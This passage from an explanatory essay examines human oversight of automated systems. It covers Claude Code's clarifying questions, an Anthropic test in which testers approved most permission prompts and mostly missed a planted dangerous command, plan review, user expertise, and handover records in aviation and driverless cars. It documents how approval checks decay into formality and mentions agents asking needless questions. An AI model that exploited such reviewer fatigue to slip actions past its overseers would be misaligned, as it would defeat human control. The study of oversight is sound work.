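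The figures suggest that the agent tends to ask more questions on harder tasks. They don't show that it asks on the tasks it would otherwise get wrong, and Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also sorted the sessions and reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

Users supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Newcomers let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the work the agent does between one human message and the next. Experienced users seem to rely on the agent more while still watching it. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

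At the time, Claude Code also asked for permission by default before taking actions, whether or not it was unsure. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Approving so many could be sensible if nearly all the actions were safe, so Anthropic tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

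This is the most direct evidence that frequent requests for approval can turn into a formality. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result.

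People looked more closely at requests that were rarer and contained more to judge. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. Users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not only because it is dangerous, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. Still, a person can review one plan more effectively than fifty separate commands.

How much a person can help also depends on what they know. Among sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors or failed tests, Anthropic's study of expertise found solid evidence that the user eventually succeeded in 4% of those with novices and 15% of those with experts, after adjusting for the kind and value of the task. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Claude rated each user's expertise from the same transcript that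 showed how the session ended, so the rating may partly reflect the outcome. But the pattern agrees with the robot experiment in which experienced people helped and novices mostly did not.

### Handovers that nobody counts

The reports on flight 447 and the Tempe crash provide little evidence of how often such handovers end in disaster. Investigators also work backwards from the crash, which makes what went wrong look more obvious than it was to the people involved.

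The BEA's report describes some of the missing cases. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise before 2009 and had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, but their aircraft had not strayed far from their flight paths. Airbus, Air France and the authorities took this as a sign that the risk was under control. They concentrated on replacing the probes and did not recognise that crews were handling the failure badly. Crews' reports were often too imprecise to show what had happened in the cockpit, and the voice recordings were often missing. Even a complete count of safe landings would therefore have made the crews' takeovers look better than they were.

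Uber's cameras could have shown how often operators looked away without a crash, but the company seldom watched the recordings. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark traffic signals is a count of successes. It doesn't show how often a car asked for help or how often the answer changed what the car did.

Better records are becoming possible. Regulation No. 157 requires each car to store data on interactions between the system and the driver. Rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor and report how their driverless vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). A record useful for judging handovers would have to include every request the system made, the time until somebody answered, and what the vehicle would have done without an answer. It would also need a sample of ordinary driving in which the system made no request, to find cases where it should have made one.
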